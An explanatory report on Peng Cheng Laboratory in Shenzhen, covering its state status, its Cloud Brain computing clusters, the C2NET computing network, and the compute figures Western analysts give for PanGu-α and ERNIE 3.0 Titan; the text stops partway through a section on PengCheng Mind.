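# How Western analysts assess Peng Cheng Laboratory's role in Chinese AI

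## What Peng Cheng Laboratory is and who has studied it

Peng Cheng Laboratory is a state-backed research institution in Shenzhen, the technology hub of Guangdong province in southern China. (Peng Cheng, which many writers spell as one word, is a nickname for Shenzhen.) Its staff work on communications, computer networks and artificial intelligence. They run a series of AI computing systems called Cloud Brain and lead a project to link computing centres across China. *Peng Cheng Lab (鹏城实验室)*, a 2025 profile by the German China-research institute MERICS, reports that Cloud Brain has helped Huawei and Baidu train large language models, the kind of AI system behind chatbots. In January 2025 the US Commerce Department put the laboratory on its Entity List of foreign bodies to which exports need a licence.

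The governments of Guangdong and Shenzhen set up the laboratory in 2018, in March according to Ding and Xiao's *Recent Trends in China’s Large Language Model Landscape* (2023). Guangdong had launched its first four provincial laboratories in December 2017, Guangzhou Daily (2017) reported. The Shenzhen one, for "cyberspace science and technology", had its main base at the Shenzhen campus of the Harbin Institute of Technology, and its partners included Tsinghua and Peking universities, Huawei, ZTE, Tencent and Shenzhen's national supercomputing centre. This was almost certainly Peng Cheng Laboratory, for which ChinAI's *Dispatch from the Beijing Academy of AI Conference (BAAI) 2019* (2019) gives almost the same list of partners, again with the Harbin campus first. The list has since grown to 21 universities, 13 research organisations and 25 companies, according to IMR Media's *Peng Cheng Laboratory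 Cyber Range*.

That first title helps explain why the laboratory appears in studies of both language models and cyberattacks. Peng Cheng Laboratory gave its field as network communications in *鹏城实验室与高校联合培养博士研究生国家专项计划*, a notice for doctoral applicants from about 2022. The specialities ranged from mobile and optical links to deep-space and underwater communication, and Cloud Brain was one of many. Western authors study the laboratory for its role in AI and security, so they cover only part of its work.

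Gao Wen, a computer scientist at Peking University and a member of the Chinese Academy of Engineering, has directed the laboratory from the start. Informa's *Wen Gao*, a speaker biography for a June 2026 conference in Shanghai, lists Gao as its founding and current director. Gao is also a deputy to the National People's Congress, China's legislature.

### Provincial or national

Analysts have placed the laboratory at both the provincial and national levels of the Chinese state. Ding and Xiao described its sponsor as a provincial-level government. MERICS's 2024 policy brief, *China's AI development model in an era of technological deglobalization*, calls it a provincial research lab owned by the provincial government. In 2025, however, MERICS opened its profile of the laboratory with a sentence about China's "national laboratory system". Song, Zhong and colleagues counted more than 100 provincial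 laboratories in their 2023 study of how Chinese provinces build them, *我国省实验室的建设体系分析与相关建议研究*. National laboratories are much rarer, and Guangdong had none until the planning period of 2016 to 2020.

Chinese official texts suggest that Peng Cheng Laboratory was promoted to a national laboratory. Guangdong's leaders launched the 2017 laboratories as a "reserve team" for national ones. Guangdong Government's *广东省科技创新“十四五”规划*, the province's science plan for 2021 to 2025, reported that the province now had two national laboratories, its first, and counted them separately from its ten provincial laboratories. The plan does not name the two, but later texts make Peng Cheng Laboratory and Guangzhou Laboratory the obvious candidates. Shenzhen Government Online listed both separately from 26 "national key laboratories", a different and more numerous class. In its annual work report, the Guangdong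 Government (2026) put the same two first in its passage on laboratories of several tiers.

The laboratory also describes itself in national terms. Its recruiters wrote around 2022 that the central authorities had approved it and that it belonged to the country's "strategic" scientific forces, and Gao called it "a national strategic research force" in China Daily (2024). None of these texts gives it the title of national laboratory. Still, the best reading is that the laboratory was provincial when it opened and had become national by about the end of 2020. If so, the analysts who called it provincial in 2023 and 2024 were giving its original rank, which was out of date by then.

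In 2019 Ding wrote that Guangdong province had opened the laboratory but that the city of Shenzhen funded and managed it. This is more specific than MERICS's statement about provincial ownership. The campus offers some support for Ding's account, since e-architect's *Pengcheng Laboratory Park Phase 1, Shenzhen* lists the city's public works bureau as the developer of its 436,500 square metres of floor space. It is unclear how the city, the province and Beijing have divided the funding since the laboratory's apparent promotion.

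### The form and the policy

The laboratory is classified as a "new-type research and development institution" (新型研发机构). Under the older Chinese funding model, Ding and Xiao explain, the National Natural Science Foundation gives grants to research teams. Under the newer one, a government founds a separate body, and universities and companies pool staff, money and equipment in it. The body can then build something too expensive for one professor's grant, such as a computing cluster, and open it to outsiders. According to MERICS, these institutions are meant to achieve breakthroughs in new technologies and connect laboratories with the market. Guangdong's plan encourages them to experiment with how they recruit, award professional titles, and control their own spending and procedures.

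The label is common. Guangdong had 251 province-level institutions of this type by 2020 and planned 50 more by 2025. Peng Cheng Laboratory stands out for its scale and its partners, and Ding and Xiao group it with only two others that matter for large AI models: the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence and Zhejiang Lab, which the Zhejiang provincial government founded with Zhejiang University and Alibaba.

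The laboratory says on its website, which MERICS quotes, that it carries out the "new-style whole-of-nation system for tackling key and core technologies". Under the whole-of-nation system, the Chinese state chooses a technology and brings firms, universities and laboratories together to work on it. Its admirers look back to "Two Bombs, One Satellite", the state programme that gave China nuclear weapons, missiles and its first satellite. Xi Jinping has revived the idea. At the Communist Party congress in October 2022, he called on the country to "resolutely win the battle over key and core technologies", in a passage that opens a chapter of MERICS's *Controlling the innovation chain* (2023).

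In AI, the policy responds to a complaint that China has too many separate models. By May 2023 Chinese firms and laboratories had produced 79 foundation models, which are large general-purpose models that others can adapt. Zhang Yunquan, a computing researcher and delegate to China's top political advisory body, argued that these models had scattered the country's computing resources and that the state should form teams, as it had for the bombs and the satellite. US export controls on advanced chips strengthened the case for sharing by making chips scarcer. The state has also tried to organise firms. In July 2023 it chose six companies, including Huawei and Baidu, to draft national standards for language models, with Shanghai AI Lab leading the work.

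MERICS doubts that all this fits together easily, because competing companies have little reason to share their resources when the state asks them to. The laboratory's declaration is also weak evidence of how it works in practice, since any Chinese institution that depends on state money has good reason to repeat the leadership's phrases. The laboratory's partner list and shared computers are better evidence.

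### The Western authors

Jeffrey Ding was the first to write about the laboratory, in 2019, in ChinAI, a newsletter of translations from Chinese writing on AI. Ding, then a doctoral candidate at Oxford, wanted to know what the new government-backed laboratories added that universities and companies could not manage alone. He relied on an anonymous contributor's notes from a conference in Beijing and on translated speeches and slides. One of the speakers was Gao Wen, the laboratory's director, so much of what ChinAI's readers learned about Peng Cheng Laboratory was his own account.

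In 2022 Dakota Cary, at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), published a survey of China's cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks where teams practise attack and defence. Cary used public Chinese-language material to study who was building the ranges and for what purpose. The survey includes Peng Cheng Laboratory as the host of one range.

Ding returned to the subject in April 2023 in a paper with Jenny Xiao, a political scientist at Columbia University, for the Centre for the Governance of AI, a British research organisation. They studied a sample of 26 large Chinese AI models from 2020 to 2022, looking at what the models could do, who had paid for and built them, and how people in China talked about them. They read the technical papers, interviewed researchers at leading Chinese laboratories, and followed the debate in the press and on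 the Chinese platforms WeChat and Zhihu. Their evidence is the broadest of any work discussed here, but the paper gives Peng Cheng Laboratory only one paragraph and a few scattered mentions.

The 2024 MERICS brief instead examined how China was adapting its AI policy to the loss of American technology. It drew on policy documents, officials' speeches and the laboratory's website. Its claim that state laboratories had given crucial support to Chinese language models was based on an English-language review from April 2023. Judging by its date and subject, that review is Ding and Xiao's paper, so the two publications are effectively one source on this point.

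The 2025 MERICS profile, a two-minute read, covers Peng Cheng Laboratory's part in military-civil fusion (the policy of sharing technology between civilian and military bodies) and the risks for Europeans who work with the laboratory. It includes counts of co-authored papers, the research fields of the laboratory's scientists, and public statements by people connected with the laboratory. MERICS remarks that such laboratories are "hardly noticed in Europe" until the US government restricts them. These publications fit that pattern, since the only one mainly about the laboratory is the MERICS profile, which appeared after the Entity List decision.

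Epoch AI, an American research group, maintains two public databases, one of AI models and one of large computing clusters, and tries to determine how much computing power each entry involved. Its staff draw on technical papers, company announcements and press reports, estimate missing figures, and note how confident they are.

Ding contributed to two of the items on this list and MERICS produced two more, so there are fewer independent sources than items. Most of the authors also rely on what the laboratory and its partners chose to publish. Ding and Xiao's interviews are the main exception.

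### The units of computing

A language model is in effect a very large formula containing adjustable numbers called parameters. GPT-3, which the American company OpenAI announced in May 2020, has 175 billion of them. Language models process text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. During training, a computer has the model predict the next token in a passage, measures the error, and adjusts every parameter slightly to reduce it. It repeats this over billions of tokens.

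Each step takes arithmetic. One operation on decimal numbers, such as a multiplication or an addition, is a FLOP, and the total for a whole training run is the model's training compute. For a model that uses all its parameters on every token, researchers use a simple approximation:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Two of the six operations come from running the text through the model, and the other four from working out how to change each parameter. GPT-3 trained on about 300 billion tokens, which gives 6 × (1.75 × 10^11) × (3 × 10^11), or about 3.15 × 10^23 FLOP.

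The formula doesn't work with the full parameter count of a "mixture-of-experts" model, because such a model uses only a fraction of its parameters on any one token. Alibaba's M6-10T had ten trillion parameters, more than fifty times as many as GPT-3, yet its developers trained it in ten days on 512 chips. Parameter counts alone are a poor guide to how much computation went into training a model.

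FLOP measures an amount of work, and FLOP per second (FLOPS, or FLOP/s) measures speed. Writers often mix up the two similar abbreviations. A petaFLOPS is a thousand trillion (10^15) operations per second, and an exaFLOPS is a thousand times faster. A machine that runs at one petaFLOPS for a day (86,400 seconds) does one petaFLOP/s-day of work, or 8.64 × 10^19 FLOP. Ding and Xiao quote 3,650 petaFLOP/s-days for GPT-3, which is the same 3.15 × 10^23 FLOP.

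Specialists also make mistakes with this conversion. Ding and Xiao give 4,095 petaFLOP/s-days in their text for Yuan 1.0, a model from the Chinese server maker Inspur. That is about 3.5 × 10^23 FLOP, but their table of models lists 4.10 × 10^23, apparently the same digits without the conversion.

AI chips are designed for this arithmetic, nearly all of which is multiplication and addition within large grids of numbers. Most of these operations can run at the same time, so an AI chip has thousands of simple multiply-and-add units working in parallel, with fast memory close by, while an ordinary processor has a few dozen versatile cores. Nvidia, an American company, makes the best-known AI chips, and Huawei's Ascend family is the main Chinese alternative. Large models need hundreds or thousands of chips that constantly exchange results, so the connections between them also matter a great deal.

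A chip's speed depends on the precision of the numbers it handles. Scientific simulations usually store each number in 64 bits, while AI training in these years mostly used 16. Shorter numbers are less exact, but the same chip can process many more of them per second. Nvidia's V100, a common choice in Ding and Xiao's sample, has a top speed of 7.8 trillion operations per second at 64 bits and 125 trillion at 16. Eight thousand V100s therefore have a combined top speed of one exaFLOPS at 16 bits but about 0.06 exaFLOPS at 64 bits, the precision that rankings of scientific supercomputers use.

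Published speeds are also normally peak speeds. A thousand V100s have a combined peak of 125 petaFLOPS, so in ten days they could in theory do 1,250 petaFLOP/s-days of work. But chips are idle much of the time while data is moved to them. At 40 percent of peak, a respectable rate for a large training run, the same machine would do 500 petaFLOP/s-days.

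## Case one: the Cloud Brain computers and the national computing network

The Cloud Brain series began in 2018 with a 100-petaFLOPS machine, according to Nanfang Daily's *首次斩获两个一等奖！广东牵头14项成果获国家科学技术奖* (2026). Ding described Cloud Brain I in ChinAI in 2019 as a cluster that combined Nvidia graphics processors (GPUs) with AI chips from Huawei and Cambricon, a Chinese chip designer. Ding did not state the numerical precision of the 100 petaFLOPS. At 16-bit precision, 800 Nvidia V100 GPUs would reach that figure.

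Cloud Brain II was a more uniform machine, whose AI processors were all Huawei's Ascend 910. Shenzhen Daily's *Pengcheng Cloud Brain II tops rankings* (2020) reported that it went into trial operation in October 2020 with 4,096 AI processors and a theoretical speed of 1 exaFLOPS (1,000 petaFLOPS) at 16 bits. *The Open-Source Ecosystem and Data-Sharing Security System*, a set of slides from about 2021 by the laboratory's director, Gao, put the chip's speed at 256 trillion operations per second, twice that of a V100. Multiplying this by 4,096 gives 1.05 exaFLOPS, so the advertised speed is just one chip's peak speed times the number of chips.

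MLPerf, an industry benchmark that measures how long a system takes to train a standard model, is a better guide to the machine's performance. In the June 2021 results that Gao presented, 1,024 of Cloud Brain II's chips trained an image classifier in 0.65 minutes, and 1,024 of Nvidia's A100s took 0.58 minutes. The Nvidia chips had a 22 percent higher peak speed but took only 11 percent less time, so Huawei's chips made slightly better use of their peak. This is a good result, though the model was small and the test used a quarter of the machine.

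The laboratory gets more publicity from the IO500, a ranking of how fast storage systems read and write data. Cloud Brain II topped it in November 2020 and Cloud Brain III in June 2026. Huawei (2026), which supplied the storage, says Cloud Brain III scored 2.8 times the previous record. Fast storage keeps chips from waiting for data, but the IO500 does not measure how fast they do arithmetic, so it cannot be used to confirm either machine's petaFLOPS.

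Cloud Brain III will reach 16,000 petaFLOPS when complete, according to both Nanfang Daily and Cailian Press's *深圳“鹏城云脑Ⅲ”存储性能登全球榜首* (2026). In mid-October 2026 the laboratory put 10,000 petaFLOPS into trial operation while construction continued, according to *“鹏城云脑Ⅲ”10000P国产算力上线试运行* (2026), from the finance site Ruisi. None of these reports gives the numerical precision. The laboratory quoted Cloud Brain II's speed at 16 bits, so the Cloud Brain III figures are most likely at 16 bits too, but Chinese companies now often advertise speeds at 8 bits or fewer. For example, at a Shanghai trade fair in July 2026, Huawei showed a unit of 1,024 Ascend 950 chips with a speed of 1 exaFLOPS at 8 bits and 2 exaFLOPS at 4 bits, according to Yang's *WAIC 2026“超节点”密集登场 国产AI基础设施迈向系统级竞争时代* (2026).

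The Cloud Brain project, led by the laboratory, won a first prize in China's National Science and Technology Progress Award on 8 July 2026. *2025年度国家科学技术奖揭晓，广东这些高校和单位传捷报！* (Zhong and colleagues, 2026) lists Huawei, Peking and Tsinghua universities, the speech-technology company iFlytek and the three state telecom carriers as partners. Shenzhen Special Zone Daily's *国产智算系统研制取得重大创新* (2026) credits the project with leading the way for 25 computing centres in Beijing, Wuhan and other cities, and with spurring more than ten Ascend clusters of 10,000 chips each and shipments of over a million chips.

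The state gave the prize to its own project, and the laboratory seems to get too much credit for Huawei's chip sales. US export controls kept Nvidia's best chips out of China from October 2022, so Huawei would have found buyers anyway. The 25 centres are better evidence of the laboratory's own influence.

### Ding's judgement and the software question

In 2019, Ding assessed Peng Cheng Laboratory favourably, with a reservation about speed figures. Ding had first looked at the Beijing Academy of AI and found little technical contribution. The academy's dean took credit for a large image dataset, but the paper introducing it came from the company Megvii, and the academy had perhaps added funding or coordination. Ding thought Peng Cheng more interesting because universities, research institutes and small companies could train models on Cloud Brain, and considered this access to computing power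 a real contribution.

Ding cautioned that people often make too much of such speeds. A total speed for chips spread across several sites is not equivalent to the same total from a single system with fast internal connections. Ding thought Cloud Brain was closer to the distributed type. The laboratory had connected Cloud Brain I to the Tianhe-2 supercomputer in Guangzhou, to a server cluster in Hefei that had cost nearly 100 million yuan, and to its own supercomputing centre in Shenzhen.

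Ding's point about access has held up well. According to Nanfang Daily, the laboratory gives outsiders 70 percent of Cloud Brain II's running time, and the machine has supported the training of nearly a thousand Chinese models. The description of Cloud Brain as scattered went out of date within a year, because Cloud Brain II has thousands of identical chips in one system, and its engineers quadrupled the speed of the data links between the chips. Ding's objection about scattered computing now applies better to C2NET, the national network that the laboratory leads.

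To reduce Chinese dependence on American tools, the laboratory planned to offer an open-source framework (a toolkit for building and training models) and a code-hosting site, in case the United States cut off access to GitHub, the dominant American site. ChinAI's anonymous contributor expected neither to achieve much and quoted an argument by the policy analysts Helen Toner and Lorand Laskai. They argued that latecomers struggle to catch up because researchers want to use the same framework as their collaborators and popular frameworks are better maintained. The contributor thought the same was true of code hosting.

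The contributor seems to have been right about code hosting. According to Gao's slides, the site has more than 26,000 projects but only about 1,500 contributors, and about 20,000 of the projects appear to be copies of code from elsewhere.

Frameworks are harder to judge. Huawei's framework, MindSpore, at first relied heavily on groups around the laboratory. Gao reported that an open-source community launched there had supplied over 60 percent of the models converted for MindSpore. In 2024 MERICS still saw an "enduring reliance" on American frameworks in China. By 2026 Huawei had sold a great many chips, which run on its own low-level software, CANN. DIGITIMES describes a cluster of Ascend chips in Shenzhen that officials present as a break from dependence on foreign technology, including software.

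But CANN works underneath the framework, and Huawei offers an adapter that lets programs written in PyTorch, the leading American framework, run on Ascend chips. Chip shipments are therefore a poor measure of how many people use MindSpore. The contributor probably underestimated how far Chinese AI software would get once developers had no choice about the hardware, but the prediction that it would not displace the American frameworks still looks sound.

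### How large the machines are

In its *GPU Clusters Documentation* (2025), Epoch AI measures the performance of machines like these by multiplying the number of chips in a cluster by the peak speed of one chip. All the chips must be on one campus. Epoch uses the highest speed available at 32, 16 or 8 bits and ignores "sparse" speeds, which chipmakers reach by assuming that half the numbers in a calculation are zero and can be skipped.

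Nvidia's H100, the standard chip for large American training runs in 2023 and 2024, has a non-sparse peak of about 0.99 petaFLOPS at 16 bits. The conversion for Cloud Brain II is then:

1,000 petaFLOPS ÷ 0.99 petaFLOPS per chip ≈ 1,010 H100s

On paper, one H100 does the work of about four of Cloud Brain II's Ascend chips, so the whole machine is equivalent to about a thousand H100s. A new machine that size would barely qualify for Epoch's list of clusters. The minimum for those built after 2024 is a thousand H100s, because the leading cluster at the end of that year was a hundred times larger.

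The table applies the same conversion to newer machines. Shenzhen has a separate city cluster, which Global Times' *Shenzhen powers up new intelligent computing cluster* (2026) covered in March. Huawei plans its SuperCluster for late 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei unveils Atlas 950 SuperCluster* (2025). Colossus, in Memphis, Tennessee, belongs to the American company xAI and was the leading cluster at the end of 2024.

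| System | Peak speed | Precision | Equivalent in H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud Brain II (2020) | 1 exaFLOPS | 16-bit | 1,000 |
| Cloud Brain III, part running in October 2026 | 10 exaFLOPS | not stated | 10,000 if 16-bit, 5,000 if 8-bit |
| Cloud Brain III, complete | 16 exaFLOPS | not stated | 16,000 if 16-bit, 8,000 if 8-bit |
| Shenzhen city cluster (2026) | 11 exaFLOPS | not stated | 11,000 if 16-bit, 5,500 if 8-bit |
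| xAI Colossus (end of 2024) | about 100 exaFLOPS | 16-bit | 100,000 |
| Huawei Atlas 950 SuperCluster (planned) | 524 exaFLOPS | 8-bit | 265,000 |

Even at 16 bits, the finished Cloud Brain III would have about a sixth of the capacity that Colossus had in 2024, and American companies have built larger clusters since. Cloud Brain III may not yet be the largest AI machine in Shenzhen. China's total AI computing capacity reached 2,185 exaFLOPS at 16 bits by the end of June 2026, according to Jinri Redian's *2026算力网发展大会9月即将在京启幕* (2026), a promotional notice for a conference that the laboratory co-hosted. The part of Cloud Brain III now running has less than half a percent of that capacity.

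The Sugon 8000, from the supercomputer maker Sugon, is the largest Chinese cluster by number of chips. Wang and Ma (2026), in *China unveils first 100,000-card AI supercluster hardware, showcases 10 frontier research applications*, call it the country's first to support more than 100,000 domestic AI cards. They give no total speed, and cards differ too much to rank the cluster by their number alone. Li Bin of Sugon told China Securities Journal (2026) that no large model could yet run on 100,000 cards. Sugon's partners had completed training runs on the order of 10,000 cards. Ding's warning about headline figures thus applies even to a machine at a single site, if its owners cannot yet use all of it on one model.

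Differences in numerical precision also cause confusion. LineShine, a scientific supercomputer at Shenzhen's national centre, reached 2.198 exaFLOPS at 64-bit precision in the test that TOP500 uses for its ranking. Cloud Brain II's figure is roughly half that, but it is a theoretical speed at 16-bit precision, so comparing the two doesn't show which machine would train a model faster.

Epoch removes the names of all Chinese systems from its public data and rounds their figures to one significant digit, so outsiders cannot tell whether Cloud Brain II is one of the entries. It was certainly large enough to be included. The threshold in 2020 was 1 percent of the largest known cluster, and even the largest at the end of 2024 was only a hundred times the size of Cloud Brain II. Epoch hides the names to protect its sources, after reports that Chinese organisations had become less open because American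 think tanks were writing about them.

Epoch AI estimates that its dataset covers 10 to 20 percent of the world's cluster capacity as of early 2025, and about the same share of Chinese capacity at 16 bits. It covers only 2 percent of the Nvidia chips designed for sale in China. Epoch has since replaced the dataset with one on data centres. Western readers therefore have no independent public record to check the laboratory's own figures against.

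### Linking the centres

The laboratory announced its plan for C2NET in May 2022 and opened the first phase a month later. According to Jinri Redian, more than 20 public computing centres joined, with a combined 2,300 petaFLOPS. If that total included all of Cloud Brain II, the other centres averaged at most 65 petaFLOPS each, so the early network consisted of one large machine and many small ones.

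*Intelligence-Endogenous Management Platform for Computing and Network Convergence* (2023) describes how a network of this kind works. Centres connect their machines, and a central scheduler tracks how busy each one is. When a user submits a job, the scheduler compares its needs and deadline with the available hardware. A centre full of GPUs suits AI training, while other chips may be better for running a finished model. The scheduler then sends the job to one or more centres, taking into account the network connections between them, and returns the result to the user. According to SHINE's *Interconnected national AI computing network debuts*, C2NET linked centres in nine cities at its debut and they could share capacity, but its builders were still working on this kind of unified scheduling.

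Mixing chip types makes this harder. A program compiled for an Nvidia chip will not run on an Ascend, so the operators must either keep a version for each type of chip or send the job only to centres with the right chips. Gao has predicted that "computing power will be like today's electricity", which users buy without caring where it comes from, but electricity does not differ between power stations the way computing power differs between chips.

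MERICS thought that C2NET could soften the effect of US export controls. The controls limit which chips Chinese developers can buy, but not how much work they get out of the chips already in China, including American ones that companies stockpiled. If sharing raised the time chips spend working from 40 to 60 percent, for example, the gain would be equivalent to having 50 percent more chips. MERICS also mentioned a technique from the laboratory and Baidu for training models jointly across cloud machines, which can reduce the computation needed.

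The argument for pooling is sound where chips stand idle, but pooling adds little when everyone's chips are busy, and by 2026 many Chinese companies were short of computing power. Dowson Tong, a senior Tencent executive, told China Securities Journal that supply was falling short. Tencent's capital spending grew by only 3 percent in 2025, below its target, mainly because it could not get enough GPUs. Tong still saw value in better scheduling, but called it a complex problem because jobs have different needs and data may be far from the chips.

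MERICS was also cautious about whether the state could organise all this. By March 2023 more than 30 Chinese cities were building or planning AI computing centres, and ministries, local governments and companies had similar network projects. MERICS warned that bureaucratic infighting could produce scattered and wasteful investment, as in earlier Chinese infrastructure programmes. Liu Liehong, the head of China's National Data Administration, shared this worry and urged local governments to avoid "blind and disorderly" construction.

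There are signs of both problems in 2026. Jinri Redian puts the national rack occupancy rate, the share of data-centre rack space in use, at 71.4 percent, so over a quarter stood empty during a shortage of computing power. This is suggestive, but some empty space is normal, and racks are useless without chips. Several networks also coexist. Sugon connected its 100,000-card machine to the National Supercomputing Internet, and Gizmodo's *China Launches 34,175-Mile AI Network That Acts Like One Massive Supercomputer* (2025) reported the launch of another network across 40 cities.

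The Chinese government wants a single national computing system, and the laboratory has a part in it. The People's Government of Hunan Province describes a test platform at the laboratory that monitors computing resources across the country. This gives the laboratory a coordinating role beyond C2NET, at least experimentally.

### Why a pool is not one large cluster

Even a well-run pool is a poor substitute for a single large cluster for training a big model. Usually, groups of chips work on different pieces of text, and each group calculates corrections to the model's parameters. The groups combine these corrections before the next step. For a model with 100 billion parameters, at 16 bits each, a full set of corrections is 200 gigabytes. Sending it once between two cities over a 100-gigabit-per-second line takes 16 seconds, and a training run has many thousands of steps. Inside a cluster,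 many links of that speed work in parallel.

Distance also adds a delay that better cables cannot remove. Gao put the delay inside Cloud Brain II at 2 microseconds. A signal in optical fibre takes about 10,000 microseconds, or 5,000 times as long, to travel the 2,000 kilometres from Shenzhen to Beijing. Each step also starts only after the slowest chip has finished the previous one, so a centre with old chips can slow down one with new chips.

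Engineers can compress the corrections that the sites exchange, or have the sites exchange them less often, at some risk to the model's quality. Faster lines also help, and the network that Gizmodo described has high-speed fibre. Its promoters say it lets distant centres work as one system. For now, though, adding up the petaFLOPS of linked centres greatly overstates the size of the model they could train together. A pool is much better suited to thousands of separate jobs that each fit within one centre, such as adapting an existing model or answering users' requests with a finished one.

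By July 2026, C2NET linked more than 40 clusters in over 20 cities, with Cloud Brain II as its hub, according to Nanfang Daily. Cloud Brain III will become another core node. The network has grown since 2022, but these figures don't measure how many jobs move between centres or whether chips stand idle less often as a result, which MERICS's argument about export controls depends on.

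## Case two: the language models trained with the laboratory's help

Ding and Xiao concluded in 2023 that three government-sponsored laboratories had played a significant role in China's recent AI development: the Beijing Academy of AI (BAAI), Zhejiang Lab and Peng Cheng Laboratory. They wrote that these laboratories often funded models or built them directly. At least one of the three helped develop 11 of the 26 models in their table, but most of this involvement was BAAI's. BAAI is among the developers of nine models, Peng Cheng Laboratory of two, and Zhejiang Lab of one, which it developed with BAAI.

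The two models Peng Cheng Laboratory helped train were PanGu-α, from April 2021, and ERNIE 3.0 Titan, from December 2021. Each was the largest of its kind in China when it appeared, so the number of models alone understates their importance. Ding and Xiao cite the developers' papers, not their own interviews, for their claims about both models, so anyone can check those claims, and several fail that check.

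### PanGu-α

PanGu-α has 207 billion parameters, compared with GPT-3's 175 billion. In *PanGu-α*, Zeng, Ren and colleagues (2021) describe filtering nearly 80 terabytes of raw text down to 1.1 terabytes, mostly Chinese, and training the model on 2,048 of Huawei's Ascend 910 chips with its MindSpore framework. The model takes up about 750 gigabytes, but a chip of that generation held 30 to 40 gigabytes. So the team divided the model's 64 layers into 16 groups of four, put each group on a different server, and split the work of each layer among eight chips. One copy of the model occupied 128 chips, and 16 copies trained on different text at the same time.

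Few training runs anywhere had used as many chips as PanGu-α, which used 2,048 in April 2021. Epoch AI ranks Google's ViT-G/14, which used the same number two months later, among the three largest runs up to that date, but it does not include PanGu-α among the record runs.

The team trained the model only briefly, however. Ding and Xiao write that it stopped after 40 billion tokens, or about 0.2 tokens per parameter. GPT-3 had 1.7. In 2022 DeepMind's researchers showed with their Chinchilla model that, for a fixed amount of computation, the best ratio is roughly 20 tokens per parameter. By that rule a model of PanGu-α's size needs more than 4 trillion tokens. The rule also gives the model that the team should have built with the computation it used:

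6 × 207 billion parameters × 40 billion tokens ≈ 5 × 10^22 FLOP ≈ 6 × 20 billion parameters × 410 billion tokens

A model a tenth of the size, trained on ten times as much text, would probably have been better. Nobody knew this in April 2021, and GPT-3 was also too large for the amount of text it was trained on.

Ding and Xiao put PanGu-α's training compute at 796 petaFLOP/s-days, about a fifth of GPT-3's. They cite the PanGu-α paper, but the figure comes from *Yuan 1.0* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2021), a paper by a competing team at Inspur. The Inspur team counted eight operations per parameter per token instead of the usual six, to include recalculating intermediate results that are discarded when chips are short of memory. For GPT-3, they used the standard total, which counts six. At six operations, PanGu-α's total is about 600 petaFLOP/s-days, a sixth of GPT-3's.

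Even the 40 billion tokens are uncertain. Zeng and colleagues never state a total. They plotted the model's error against the number of tokens, and outsiders probably read the figure off that chart. But in their table of training settings they list 130,000 steps with 2,048 passages each and another 130,000 steps with 1,024 passages each. Every passage was 1,024 tokens long:

130,000 × (2,048 + 1,024) × 1,024 ≈ 409 billion tokens

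This is ten times as many, and it would put PanGu-α's compute above GPT-3's. The table may describe a schedule that the team did not complete. The model also did only modestly better than the 13-billion-parameter version, which fits a short run. Its perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts unseen text, was 15.59, against 17.69 for the smaller model. The lower count therefore seems more likely, though Western accounts state it with more confidence than it deserves. By either count, the model fell far short of Chinchilla's ratio.

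Ding and Xiao present the early stop as evidence that a lack of computing power held Chinese models back. Zeng and colleagues give no reason for stopping. They report that they halved the number of chips midway "to conduct other experiments", and that the model was "under-trained" because its error was still falling when training ended.

The arithmetic makes a simple shortage of chips unlikely. At 40 percent of their peak speed, 2,048 Ascend chips could process 40 billion tokens in about three days and match the computation used to train GPT-3 in about 17. Even at 10 percent of peak, the 40 billion tokens would take only 11 days. The team more likely had limited time on a shared machine, or trouble sustaining a long run on new hardware and software. Ding and Xiao's reading is right only in the weaker sense that other work was competing for the chips. Their reading fits the successor model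 better. *PanGu-Σ* (2023) reports training on 512 Ascend chips for about 100 days and describes a limited computation budget.

It is also unclear how good the full-size model was. Zeng and colleagues ran standard tests on the versions with 2.6 and 13 billion parameters. They showed samples of the largest version's poems, summaries and fiction, and judged roughly 90 percent of such output acceptable. Wu and colleagues later reported that Yuan 1.0, with 245 billion parameters, had beaten "PanGu-α", and Ding and Xiao repeated the claim. But the scores Wu and colleagues used for PanGu-α match those of the 13-billion-parameter version. *Psy-LLM* (2023) notes that the developers had not released the largest version, so outsiders could not easily run a fairer test.

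### ERNIE 3.0 Titan

Baidu's ERNIE 3.0 Titan, with 260 billion parameters, was the largest Chinese dense model of its time. A dense model uses all its parameters on every token. Sun, Wang and colleagues (*ERNIE 3.0 Titan*, 2021) trained it on Nvidia V100s at Baidu and Ascend 910s at Peng Cheng Laboratory, using Baidu's PaddlePaddle framework.

Baidu's engineers had to adapt PaddlePaddle to make it work well on the laboratory's machine. The Ascend chips were fast at 16-bit arithmetic but slow to start small calculations, and they handled inputs of varying length badly. The engineers padded the inputs to fixed sizes and redistributed the layers among the chips. The redistribution more than doubled the training speed with only 22 percent more chips (1,920 in the largest set-up). This work may have been more useful to Baidu than the computing time, because it adapted the company's software to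 a large Chinese cluster almost a year before the United States restricted sales of Nvidia's best chips.

Ding and Xiao give two totals for Titan's training compute, 4.2 × 10^22 FLOP in their table and 3,634 petaFLOP/s-days (3.1 × 10^23 FLOP) in their text. The larger total, about seven times the smaller, is GPT-3's compute. Ding and Xiao derive it from a 28-day run on 2,048 V100s, but that run is a hypothetical that Sun and colleagues used to explain how hard it is to train a model like GPT-3. They took the 3.14 × 10^23 FLOP that GPT-3 needs, which equals 3,634 petaFLOP/s-days, and worked out how long 2,048 V100s would take at half their peak speed.

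The lower total is no better, because it implies that Titan trained on 27 billion tokens, whereas its much smaller predecessor, ERNIE 3.0, had trained on 375 billion. Ding and Xiao's entry for ERNIE 3.0 is also wrong, by a factor of nearly 10,000. They list 2.4 × 10^18 FLOP for a model with 10 billion parameters and 375 billion tokens, which gives about 2.3 × 10^22. Titan was still in training when Sun and colleagues published, so they had no final total to report, and the entry for Titan should be "unknown". If it eventually trained on as much text as ERNIE 3.0, its compute was about 5.9 × 10^23 FLOP, nearly twice GPT-3's, but that is a guess.

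This undermines one of Ding and Xiao's broader findings, that some Chinese models matched or surpassed GPT-3 in training compute. The finding may still be true, but neither of their two examples, Titan and Yuan 1.0, supports it. The figure for Titan is actually GPT-3's. The figure for Yuan 1.0, 4,095 petaFLOP/s-days, includes the repeated calculations. Without them, it is about 3,070, or 16 percent less than GPT-3's.

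### PengCheng Mind

With PengCheng Mind, the laboratory moved from helping companies to developing a model under its own name. The model had versions with 7 billion and 200 billion parameters. The developers used MindSpore and worked entirely on Chinese hardware and software, through the C2NET computing network. When the laboratory described the model on its code-hosting site in about October 2023, it had been trained on one trillion tokens and training was continuing.

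The developers did not specify which version had seen the trillion tokens, and the answer changes the compute almost thirtyfold:

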